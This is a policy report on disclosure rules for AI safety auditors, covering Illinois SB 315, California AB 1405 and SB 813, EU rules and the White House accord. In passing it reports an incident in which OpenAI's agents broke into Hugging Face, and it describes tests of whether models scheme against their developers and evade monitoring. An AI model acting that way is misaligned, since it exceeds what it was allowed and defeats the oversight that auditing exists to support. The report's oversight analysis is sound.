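# What AI safety auditors should disclose about their methods, access and conflicts of interest

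## Who audits AI developers, and what must readers take on trust?

In an AI safety audit, an outside organisation examines how a developer handles the dangers its AI models may pose. These dangers are mostly large: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, theft of the model itself, and models that act against the wishes of the people running them. Developers run their own tests for these dangers, but a company about to release a product has reasons to be satisfied with its own results. Most of the people who will depend on the product cannot test it themselves.

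An audit's readers include regulators, insurers, investors, businesses deciding whether to build on a model, and the general public, and they do not all see the same document. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, while outsiders read a summary or a redacted version. Under that arrangement, most readers would judge an audit from a text that leaves out much of what the auditor saw.

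### Testing a model and auditing a company

People use the word "audit" loosely for two kinds of work. An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. For example, evaluators might hide a string of text in a target computer system, tell the model to break in and find it, and count how often it succeeds. In an audit in the strict sense, auditors check a developer's claims, controls or conduct against stated criteria and conclude whether the developer meets them. The criteria often come from the developer's own frontier AI framework, a written set of protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. A typical framework lists levels of dangerous capability and what the company must do when a model reaches one. US states including California and New York have passed laws on assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from AI.

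The term "audit" has no settled meaning in this field. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the broad term and reserve "frontier AI auditing" for work that verifies a developer's claims, measures its systems and practices against standards, and relies on deep access to non-public information. They wrote that frontier AI auditing, defined this way, did not yet exist in December 2025. The same paper nonetheless counts a review by the non-profit METR, which examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, among the first audits at the lowest of its four AI Assurance Levels. These levels rate how much confidence an audit can support.

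This distinction matters because a developer can comply fully with a framework that requires very little. Suppose the only commitment on biological weapons in a company's framework is that, before each release, staff will give the model a multiple-choice microbiology test and a committee will read the score. The framework doesn't specify what score is too high or what the committee should do about one. The staff run the test, the model gets nearly everything right, the committee reads the score, and the company releases the model. An auditor who checks the records can honestly report full compliance, but a reader who takes "complied with its safety framework" to mean "safe" has drawn a conclusion the audit doesn't support. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues treat meaningful standards as a precondition for useful auditing.

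Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too little, because some of the gravest risks may arise while the company is still using the model internally, and many depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where it runs. Apollo argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo was seeking the role that its argument favours at the time, but this does not undermine the point about timing.

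*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as a function within the company that checks governance, risk management and controls and reports directly to the board. It is designed to have unrestricted access to company information, which few outsiders get. A company may hire an outside firm to do some or all of the work, but this does not by itself make the audit external, because the auditor still answers to the board. The public learns the result only if the company chooses to release it.

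In late 2025, most outside checks were evaluations. Gomez and colleagues found many commissioned tests of particular capabilities and safeguards, but little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide governance or compliance with the safety frameworks.

### Who does the work

Few organisations are equipped to audit AI developers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), based in California, tests, among other things, how far models can carry out AI research on their own, and in 2026 it began investigating incidents at developers. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Irregular, a commercial testing firm, measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body whose mission is to tell governments what frontier models can do. It has been building its evaluation team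 since November 2023 and tests some models before release. Accountancy firms give opinions on developers' information security controls in SOC 2 reports, which do not cover whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

Developers usually hire their auditors, or at least invite them. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, participation was voluntary, evaluators typically worked under confidential, case-by-case contracts, and they relied on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but it too needs a developer's permission to see anything that is not public.

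The developer often also publishes the results in the system card, a document released with a model that describes its abilities and risks. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK government institutes, METR and Apollo among its testers and said that it reports their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". In another answer, the respondent acknowledged using outside organisations but declined to name them. Without names, readers cannot look up the testers' records, let alone their ties to the company.

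Arrangements changed quickly in the autumn of 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for an extended period with nearly the access of an employee. Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture, through its specialist AI business, Faculty. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, names four assessors: METR, Apollo, and two research labs, Transluce and Goodfire. Between these two announcements, leading developers signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to independent external auditors. As Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they examine and what reaches the public.

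### What outside assessment is for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, gives the developers' own account of why they bring in outsiders. It lists confirmation, robustness and supplementation as the three functions of third-party assessment.

In confirmation, the outsider checks the developer's own work. The outsider can rerun the developer's tests to see whether the results match, or review whether the tests measure what the developer says they measure. A quiz on pathogens, for instance, may show a model's general knowledge of microbiology but reveal little about its ability to build a weapon. The outsider can also review the whole chain of reasoning from test results to the decision to release. Rerunning tests is expensive, though, and results can vary because models behave somewhat randomly. A review of methods will not catch mistakes testers made while running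 the tests, and a review of the reasoning relies on documents that describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they do work.

To check robustness, the outsider tests the same safety claims with its own methods instead of the developer's, or attacks the safeguards as a criminal would. If different methods lead to the same answer, that answer deserves more confidence. But much depends on the tester's skill, and the Forum concedes that even expert teams may miss a new line of attack. The Forum also allows the developer's own staff to do this kind of assessment if they are "sufficiently independent" of the teams whose work is in question, which is a generous reading of "third-party".

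Supplementation means giving the developer expertise or extra staff. For example, a biosecurity specialist may design a test that the company's engineers could not have, which the company then uses internally. This work may well make a model safer, but it doesn't let outside readers check the developer's claims.

OpenAI's announcement of four assessors mixes these functions. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which is close to confirmation. Apollo will run its own tests of whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this, which fits robustness. Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find and fix faults. It will publish its findings, but the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. Its task is therefore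 mostly supplementation, and the "four independent assessors" do not amount to four checks of the same kind.

The Frontier Model Forum excludes regulatory compliance assessments from its account. The three functions it describes therefore concern whether safety claims about a model are justified, not whether a company has obeyed the law.

### Why readers depend on disclosure

Much of the evidence in an audit has to stay confidential. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a nerve agent would itself be dangerous, and details of a company's security would help thieves. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and they want auditors mainly so that someone trustworthy can examine what the public cannot. They and the Frontier Model Forum disagree about how much auditors should see. The Forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary", whereas Brundage and colleagues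 want access deep enough, at the highest level of assurance, to rule out serious deception by the company. Both sides have a stake in the answer. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to open their files, and several of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would review those files.

For now, the developer largely decides who audits it and what they can see. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the assessors' teams and choose which of its staff they may speak to, and it can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that give Apollo some protection. OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential material,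 including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the gaps affect what it can conclude. Without that explanation, readers could not tell whether a conclusion had strong evidence behind it.

The difficulty is greatest when an audit finds no problems, because a clean result can come from a safe model, a weak test or a lenient tester. Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the problem. Suppose one model in five has a certain dangerous ability and the test never raises a false alarm.

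- If the test catches the ability nine times in ten, a clean result cuts the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 2%.
- If the test catches it only three times in ten, the chance after a clean result is still about 15%.
- If a tester uses the stronger test but, to keep the client happy, leaves half of the bad findings out of the report, the chance is about 12%.

Any of these audits could lead to the same published statement, that testers found no dangerous capability. To tell the audits apart, readers need to know how hard the testers tried to find one and what they stood to lose by reporting bad news.

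The strength of testing varies considerably even within one organisation. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sets out three planned tiers of testing. The lightest consists of automated tests that take a few days, which the institute warned have low accuracy and give low confidence of capturing a model's most advanced abilities. The heaviest takes several weeks and has specialists try to get harmful help from the model. "AISI tested the model" would be true in either case. The institute also considered the science too new for any evaluation to certify a system as safe, and a report that finds no problems but omits this caveat invites more trust than the testers would claim.

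### Rigour and independence

Readers should therefore judge an audit's rigour and its independence separately. Rigour is the ability to find a problem if there is one, and it depends on suitable methods, enough access and time, competent people, and an honest statement of what remains uncertain. Independence is freedom from interests, relationships and controls that could bias the audit or its reporting. An auditor may be rigorous but soften its findings, or be independent but miss a problem because it did not look in the right place.

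Accenture's evaluation work at Anthropic is designed to be rigorous, but its independence is open to doubt. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators will be able to observe models during training, follow the decisions about them and talk directly to employees, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Access and money do not guarantee good work. Anthropic is also paying Accenture directly, and the two were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation work, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on embedded evaluators, also reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.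 One of the letter's minimum conditions was that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident had roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit carried it out, and METR's policy of refusing AI companies' money removes the most obvious financial pressure. Its independence is still open to question, because OpenAI controlled the visits and critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, object to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The limits on its rigour were clearer. Mother Jones reports that the team had two days on site at first and six in the end, and had so much material to review that it gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents. The investigators acknowledge in their report that these agents have "significantly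 worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", and one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

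## What do the laws require an auditor to disclose?

No law required the investigators of the Hugging Face incident to disclose how heavily they had relied on AI agents. From 2028, Illinois will require auditors of the largest AI developers to describe their methods, the kind of information they reviewed and their staff's conflicts of interest. California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. The European Union has binding audit rules for large online platforms and a voluntary code for AI developers, and six US technology companies have signed a one-page accord with the White House. These documents differ considerably in what an auditor must disclose, and even more in who can read the disclosures.

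### The Illinois audit report

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit rule to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Illinois was the third state to put safety duties on such companies, after California and New York, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes further than either by requiring an independent audit every year. The other two states only require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls "a self-described policy commitment".

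The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The company must then hire an auditor every year. It must publish the audit within 30 days of receiving the report, but the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028. The duty to publish a frontier AI framework begins in Illinois on the same day as the audit duty, so a company's first audit may cover only a short period under the Illinois rules, although California has required such frameworks since January 2026.

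The enacted audit clause, Section 10(d), has the same wording as in the bill the Illinois Senate passed on 21 May 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists four Senate amendments before that vote and none in the House, which passed the bill 110 to 0 six days later.

The clause lists seven things that the report must contain, starting with a description of whether the developer "has substantially complied with the requirements of this Section". That section, Section 10, covers the framework, the transparency reports for new models, the quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments sent to the state, and a ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not cover whistleblower protections or the duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which is in Section 15. Latham & Watkins describes the audit more broadly than the clause does, as a check on compliance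 with the act's requirements in general. An auditor may still come across an unreported incident, because the framework has to cover how the company identifies and responds to incidents. But the clause doesn't require the auditor to check whether the company told the state.

The framework must address ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The company chooses those thresholds itself, so it can set weak ones and still comply.

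The report must describe any material deviations the auditor finds, explain them and the reasons for them, and give any recommendations for improvement. Suppose a company's framework promises that a safety committee will review every model before release, but the company skips the review for one model because a competitor has just launched. The auditor would have to report the missed review and the reason for it. But the act does not define "material", so the auditor decides which lapses are too small to mention.

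The report must also give a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, which are its arrangements for making sure that staff follow its rules. The auditor has to consider whether the company has put senior people in charge and given them the power to act. Latham & Watkins suggests that such controls could include a chief AI safety officer, board oversight of catastrophic risk, and written procedures for escalating incidents. This assessment may be the most useful part of the report, because a company can meet its commitments one year through luck or the efforts of a few people, and its controls are a better guide to whether it will meet them the next year.

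The report must also list the personnel involved in the audit. The act does not require it to give their qualifications or former employers, but an outsider who has the names can look these up.

The item on conflicts of interest covers the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts and "any conflicts of interest of any personnel involved in the audit", but it does not expressly cover the conflicts of the auditing organisation itself. For example, a consultancy might audit a developer and also earn commissions by selling the developer's models to other clients. If no one on the audit team works on those sales or owns shares in the developer, the consultancy could describe its procedures, state that no team member has a conflict, and leave the commissions out. A careful auditor would disclose them anyway, and the state might argue that the law requires it, but the wording doesn't settle whether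 it does.

The report must describe "the methodology of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed". The act has no other rule on methodology disclosure and doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. The word "nature" suggests that an auditor could name the kinds of material it saw, such as test logs or committee minutes, without listing individual documents. The clause also doesn't require auditors to state what they could not see. This matters because the act entitles auditors to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work but lets developers restrict how auditors handle those materials, for instance by forbidding them to take copies away.

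Finally, the lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results, which makes a named person answerable for the conclusions, at least in reputation. An auditor who signs a careless report faces no penalty under the act, though other laws may apply. The act penalizes the developer instead. A developer that fails to have an audit performed, or to publish a compliant report, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Because the rule covers only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the first penalty is less than 0.2% of the revenue that brought the company under the rule.

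Besides these disclosures, Illinois sets two financial conditions. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make the payment, or its amount, depend on the results. The first condition would rule out an auditor that owns shares in the developer, or the reverse. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether the consultancy's commissions would count. The second condition stops a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor can still hope to be hired again next year. The act doesn't limit how many years in a row the same auditor can serve, or require a cooling-off period for staff who move between the two organisations.

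The act requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects this to shrink the pool of candidates in the short term, because financial auditors and compliance consultants may lack the technical knowledge, and AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the independence the act requires. A smaller pool would put some pressure on developers and auditors to read "financial interest" narrowly.

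### California's registry of auditors

California's AB 1405 regulates the people who perform AI audits and leaves it to other laws to require the audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the earlier drafts and the final text, which became law on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency.

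A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That probably includes checking whether a developer follows the framework that California requires it to publish, but not testing how well a model can carry out cyberattacks when an outside firm does this for the developer before a release. Much of the work that METR, Apollo and Irregular do today may therefore fall outside the law.

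When auditors register, they must supply their business name, contact details, certifications, a standard operating procedure, a list of the California laws under which they conduct audits, and a description of their services in at most 500 words. The agency publishes all of this on its website, with a notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state.

The operating procedure is the closest thing in AB 1405 to a public methodology disclosure. It must refer to any standards the auditor applies and describe the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its protocols. The auditor may redact trade secrets. An earlier draft would have required auditors to describe their protocols "in sufficient detail to enable a third party to assess" whether their audits followed recognised standards, and to include documents substantiating their claims. Under the final text,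 an auditor may be able to comply by naming a standard and explaining in a paragraph why it trusts its methods. The procedure describes the auditor's general practice, so it won't show what the auditor did in a particular audit.

That information belongs in the audit report, which must contain:

- the scope and objectives of the audit
- the results, with the documentation needed to show their basis
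- measures that would address each deficiency, where appropriate
- a description of whether the company has adopted and followed its own safety standards, within the scope of the audit
- the audit's limitations
- a signed and dated statement that the audit met the law's requirements.

The strongest rule on this list is the one on limitations, which requires the auditor to disclose any matters within the scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems or access available to it. For example, if the audit's scope included how a developer's own staff use an unreleased model, and the developer refused to show the auditor, the auditor would have to disclose that gap in its report. The Illinois law has no such rule, so an Illinois auditor in the same position could describe the records it reviewed and leave readers to work out what was missing.

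AB 1405 does not require an audit report to name the people who did the audit or to declare their conflicts of interest. The only party the auditor has to give the report to is the company it audited, and the law does not require that company to publish it. The auditor must keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years, which may help an investigator later but does not help a customer who is deciding now whether to trust a model.

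The signed statement partly fills the gap on conflicts of interest. The law requires auditors to be independent, so an auditor who signs is also vouching for its own independence. Readers of the report get that assurance without the facts they would need to check it.

The independence rules behind the statement are more detailed than those of Illinois. An auditor may not audit a company if it has "a financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" that one would reasonably expect to impair its independence or objectivity. The word "business" makes it easier to argue that the rule covers the consultancy with its commissions, but someone would still have to show that the relationship was likely to impair its judgement. Reasonable payment for the audit is not in itself a prohibited interest. The law also bans self-review, in which an auditor assesses its own work, such as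 a control it designed or operated for the company.

The rules on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit became looser as the bill went through the legislature. An earlier draft barred an auditor from accepting a job with a company within 12 months of completing an audit of it, and had to override California's general restrictions on such employment bans. The final law bars an individual from seeking, negotiating for or accepting a job with the company only "while participating in the audit", so they can apply as soon as they finish. The ban prevents the most obvious conflict, but an auditor who hopes for a job afterwards still has reason to be agreeable during the audit, and a 12-month wait would have weakened that incentive.

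The remaining 12-month rule bars an auditor from assigning someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, that person worked for the company in a position with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit. A former employee who had worked on something else could join the audit team immediately.

A licensed accountant or accounting firm can meet many of these requirements by following its profession's rules on conduct and on attestation (issuing formal opinions about another party's claims). The law then treats it as meeting the independence rules, and also the rules on the report's contents if the report addresses the required subject matter. Accountants are still bound by their profession's long-standing rules on independence, but those rules were not written for AI audits. An accountant's report may also deal with limitations differently from another auditor's.

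AB 1405 also lets any natural person report misconduct by a registered auditor through the agency's website. The agency may investigate. If it finds a violation, it may remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General, but only after the auditor has had a chance to fix or contest the problem. For accountants, the state's Board of Accountancy investigates instead. Auditors may not prevent their employees from reporting misconduct or retaliate against those who do. The agency must keep the reports while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward, but it does not have to publish them, so an auditor with a clean registry entry may still have been reported.

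### California's verification organisations

SB 813, the second California law, was enacted on the same day. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a status called "independent verification organization", or IVO, for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. The benefit to a developer is modest. If someone sues it over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case but doesn't decide it.

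The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and the criteria for choosing IVOs. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use. The agency must consider how the applicant identifies and manages conflicts of interest, and whether its operations or management depend on the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. The grounds the agency must consider for suspending an IVO include conflicts that impair its independence and material misrepresentations in its audit reports.

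An IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. Each report must summarise its standards and methodologies and describe any changes to its governance policies or sources of funding that bear on its conflicts of interest or independence. Neither Section 10(d) in Illinois nor AB 1405 requires an auditor to disclose funding from anyone other than the company under audit. Under SB 813, an auditor that took a large grant from one developer's main investor would probably have to disclose it, even if it never audited that developer.

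These disclosures concern the organisation, not its individual audits. SB 813 doesn't list what an IVO's report on a particular company must contain. It also doesn't require the agency to publish the annual reports, although they may well become public once they reach the Legislature.

### The European rules

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. These audits don't cover AI models as such, but Article 37 of the act is a useful comparison because it lists more disclosures than either California law. The article, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the audit report to name the audited company and the auditing organisations. The report must also include "a declaration of interests", a description of the elements audited and the methodology,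 the main findings, and a list of third parties the auditors consulted.

The declaration of interests fills the gap in the Illinois clause, at least in principle, because it covers more than personnel. The list of third parties is also unusual. If an auditor has an outside laboratory run its technical tests, readers can learn this from the list and look into the laboratory's ties too. Article 37 also requires the auditor to explain why it could not audit a particular element, much as AB 1405 does. The company must publish the report, subject to redactions.

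Article 37 limits other business between the auditor and the company more strictly than the American laws do. An auditor must not have provided non-audit services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit, and it must commit not to provide them in the 12 months after. It may not audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years or accept fees that depend on the result. Under the EU's more detailed rules for these audits, on EUR-Lex, the audited company should pay particular attention to non-audit services when it checks an auditor's independence. The rules also allow several organisations to carry out an audit together and pool their expertise, but each must be independent by itself, and the report should specify which of them was responsible for which part. The same arrangement could help with frontier AI, where few organisations have both audit experience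 and technical skill.

AI developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, signatories agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test those models. A company can go without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looked for suitable evaluators and found none. In its report to the European Commission's AI Office, the company must include any available reports from the external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why it chose those evaluators or why it used none.

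The Code therefore gives the regulator the developer's reasons for choosing its evaluator, which the Illinois law doesn't. But the Code's external-evaluator provisions mainly cover evaluations, not whether a company kept its commitments, and the public may see only a summary of what the AI Office receives.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is much less demanding. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that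 the monitoring works, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and to appoint an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

The outsider assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", and the board committee receives the report. None of the four layers defines "independent", lists what a report should contain, or provides for publication. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. A company could keep to the accord by hiring a firm in which it owns shares, if it considered the firm independent, and the public might never learn who the firm was or what it found.

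The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets a company choose between two kinds of work. An evaluator might attack a model's safeguards and report how often they failed, while an auditor might check whether staff had followed the monitoring rules. Either could help the board, but if a company says only that it has met the accord, readers can't tell which kind of work the outsider did.

### Can the rules work without agreed standards?

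Opponents of these laws have argued that it is too early to regulate AI auditors because nobody has settled how to audit AI. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" at a committee hearing, according to Citizen Portal. She said the field lacks objective standards and professional frameworks for judging auditors, and warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to uneven audits and "breed distrust". A poor auditor could point to its state registration number, which AB 1405 requires on its advertising, and customers might take it as a sign of quality despite the notice on the agency's website.

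Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements and that registered auditors could bring similar confidence to AI. He called the bill "a good first step". His comparison supports Bennett's position just as much, since financial auditors have detailed shared standards to work from. SB 813 addresses Bennett's objection more directly. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a voluntary and flexible framework, with working groups in which outside experts and companies help identify AI safety standards. These groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

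According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the January 2026 version of the bill, which came from an organisation called Fathom, would have created a new state commission on AI standards and safety. The final law instead gives the work to an existing agency and requires it to consider existing standards and consult widely. The law does not guarantee that the working groups will agree on anything by 2028.

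The final text of AB 1405 also makes some allowance for the objection. An earlier draft would have started the system in January 2027 and required auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards". The enacted version starts two years later and adds "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Illinois made no such allowance and requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The meaning of that phrase is fairly clear for company accounts but much less clear for frontier AI. An auditor could borrow general rules about planning the work, gathering enough evidence and documenting it, but these don't specify how many times a tester should attempt an attack before calling a safeguard effective.

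Bennett's objection is strong against any rule that treats registration or a reference to standards as proof of good work, but weaker against disclosure. An auditor can report which records it examined, how many staff it interviewed, and which tests it ran without an agreed standard. Readers need this detail more where no standard exists, because they learn very little from "we followed industry standards." The California laws rely on disclosure to make up for the missing standards, yet they send most of the details of an audit to the audited company.

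### What could still change

Much of this depends on rules the states have yet to write. Under AB 1405, California's Government Operations Agency can adopt regulations, including further professional standards on independence, and could use them to restore a cooling-off period after an audit. Under SB 813, the agency decides how much an applicant must reveal about conflicts of interest.

Under Section 17 of the Illinois law, a developer could comply by following designated federal rules instead of the state's own. The state's emergency management agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that meet certain conditions. One condition is that the federal rules require independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to those of Illinois. They would also have to cover incident reporting, which Illinois's own audit clause leaves out. The White House accord would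 be hard to fit under this provision because it is voluntary and its audit commitment is so limited.

Congress could also override the state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. The measures described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), dated 26 October, do not do this. The two executive orders that accompanied the accord concern the government's use of the term "super intelligence" and a website for public services. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, around the start of February 2027. The accord's signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress codified the steps without listing required disclosures, and barred states from requiring their own, the public could lose the Illinois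 reports before the first one appeared.

### The rules compared

| Rules | Force and timing | Methods and limits of the audit | Conflicts and independence | Who receives the disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding on large developers; audits from 1 January 2028 | Methodology and nature of information reviewed | Report covers conflict procedures, staff conflicts and names; no financial interest in either direction; no payment tied to results | Public and state, in redacted form |
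| California AB 1405 | Binding on auditors from 1 January 2029 | General procedure in public registry; scope, basis of results and limitations in report | No impairing interests or self-review; report need not list conflicts or staff | Audited company; public sees registry entry only |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary; state criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Yearly summary of standards and methodologies | Yearly report on relevant changes in funding and governance; no payment tied to results | State agency and Legislature |
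| EU DSA, Article 37 | Binding on very large online platforms and search engines | Elements audited, methodology, and reasons for any element left out | Declaration of interests; limits on non-audit services; ten-year limit; no payment tied to results | Public and regulators, with redactions for the public |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, for developers of the most advanced models | Available reports from external evaluators | Developer explains its choice of evaluator | EU AI Office; public may see a summary |
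| White House accord | Voluntary; signed 29 September 2026 | No required contents | Auditor or evaluator must be "independent", with no definition | Committee of the company's board |

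## What should an audit report say about its methods?

An auditor might meet the Illinois requirement to describe its methodology by writing that its team ran automated tests and consulted experts, but that description would fit a poor audit as well as a careful one.

Evaluators have much fuller guidance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. *Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators on running automated tests. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives a developer's view of what evaluators should report. None of these documents explains how to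 report a compliance audit. Each disclosure about an evaluation lets a reader catch a different mistake, so the disclosures are worth discussing in turn.

### What the testers tested

A report should start by stating what claim its test can support. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim: a model can do something when testers push it as hard as they credibly can, one model outperforms another under equal conditions, or safeguards withstand a certain kind of attack. A test for comparing models may give them all the same tools, which will suit some models badly. If the report then concludes from a low score that a model lacks the ability, readers who know the test's purpose can see that the conclusion goes too far.

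McCaslin and colleagues also want the report to describe who might misuse the model, how, and which of its abilities would help them. It should then state which scores would be strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability. In their invented example, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, so the testers need more evidence.

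Stating the exact model version lets readers check whether the testers examined the model that the public will use. Developers often test before training is complete, and an earlier version may be less capable. If the versions differ, McCaslin and colleagues want an estimate of the difference. The International Network also wants evaluators to name the company that ran the model for them, because some providers compress a model to save money or configure it badly, which makes it perform worse than it should.

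The report should also state whether the safeguards were on or off. If they were on, a low score may only mean that the model refused to answer, and a criminal who got around the safeguards would have a model more capable than the score suggests. A test with the safeguards off doesn't measure how well they work. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both ways, partly because removing safeguards can damage a model's performance. They cite an OpenAI model that scored better with its safeguards than without them on two tests. The report should also give the number of questions the model refused, which helps readers interpret either result.

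Readers need to know what the tasks were like, how many there were and who wrote the answers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but no sample question. Readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan several steps, so they couldn't judge what the score meant. A sample question with the dangerous details blacked out would have helped.

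Even a change in answer format can hide an increase in ability. OpenAI's report on its o3 model included a virology test in which the model picked one correct answer from several. Both o3 and an older model, o1, scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, the non-profit that designed the test, later gave both models the harder version it recommends, in which they must find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when OpenAI released the report. OpenAI stated the format it used but did not explain that this format might hide a difference between the models.

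### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Test results also depend heavily on the "harness", the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model didn't lose track of it.

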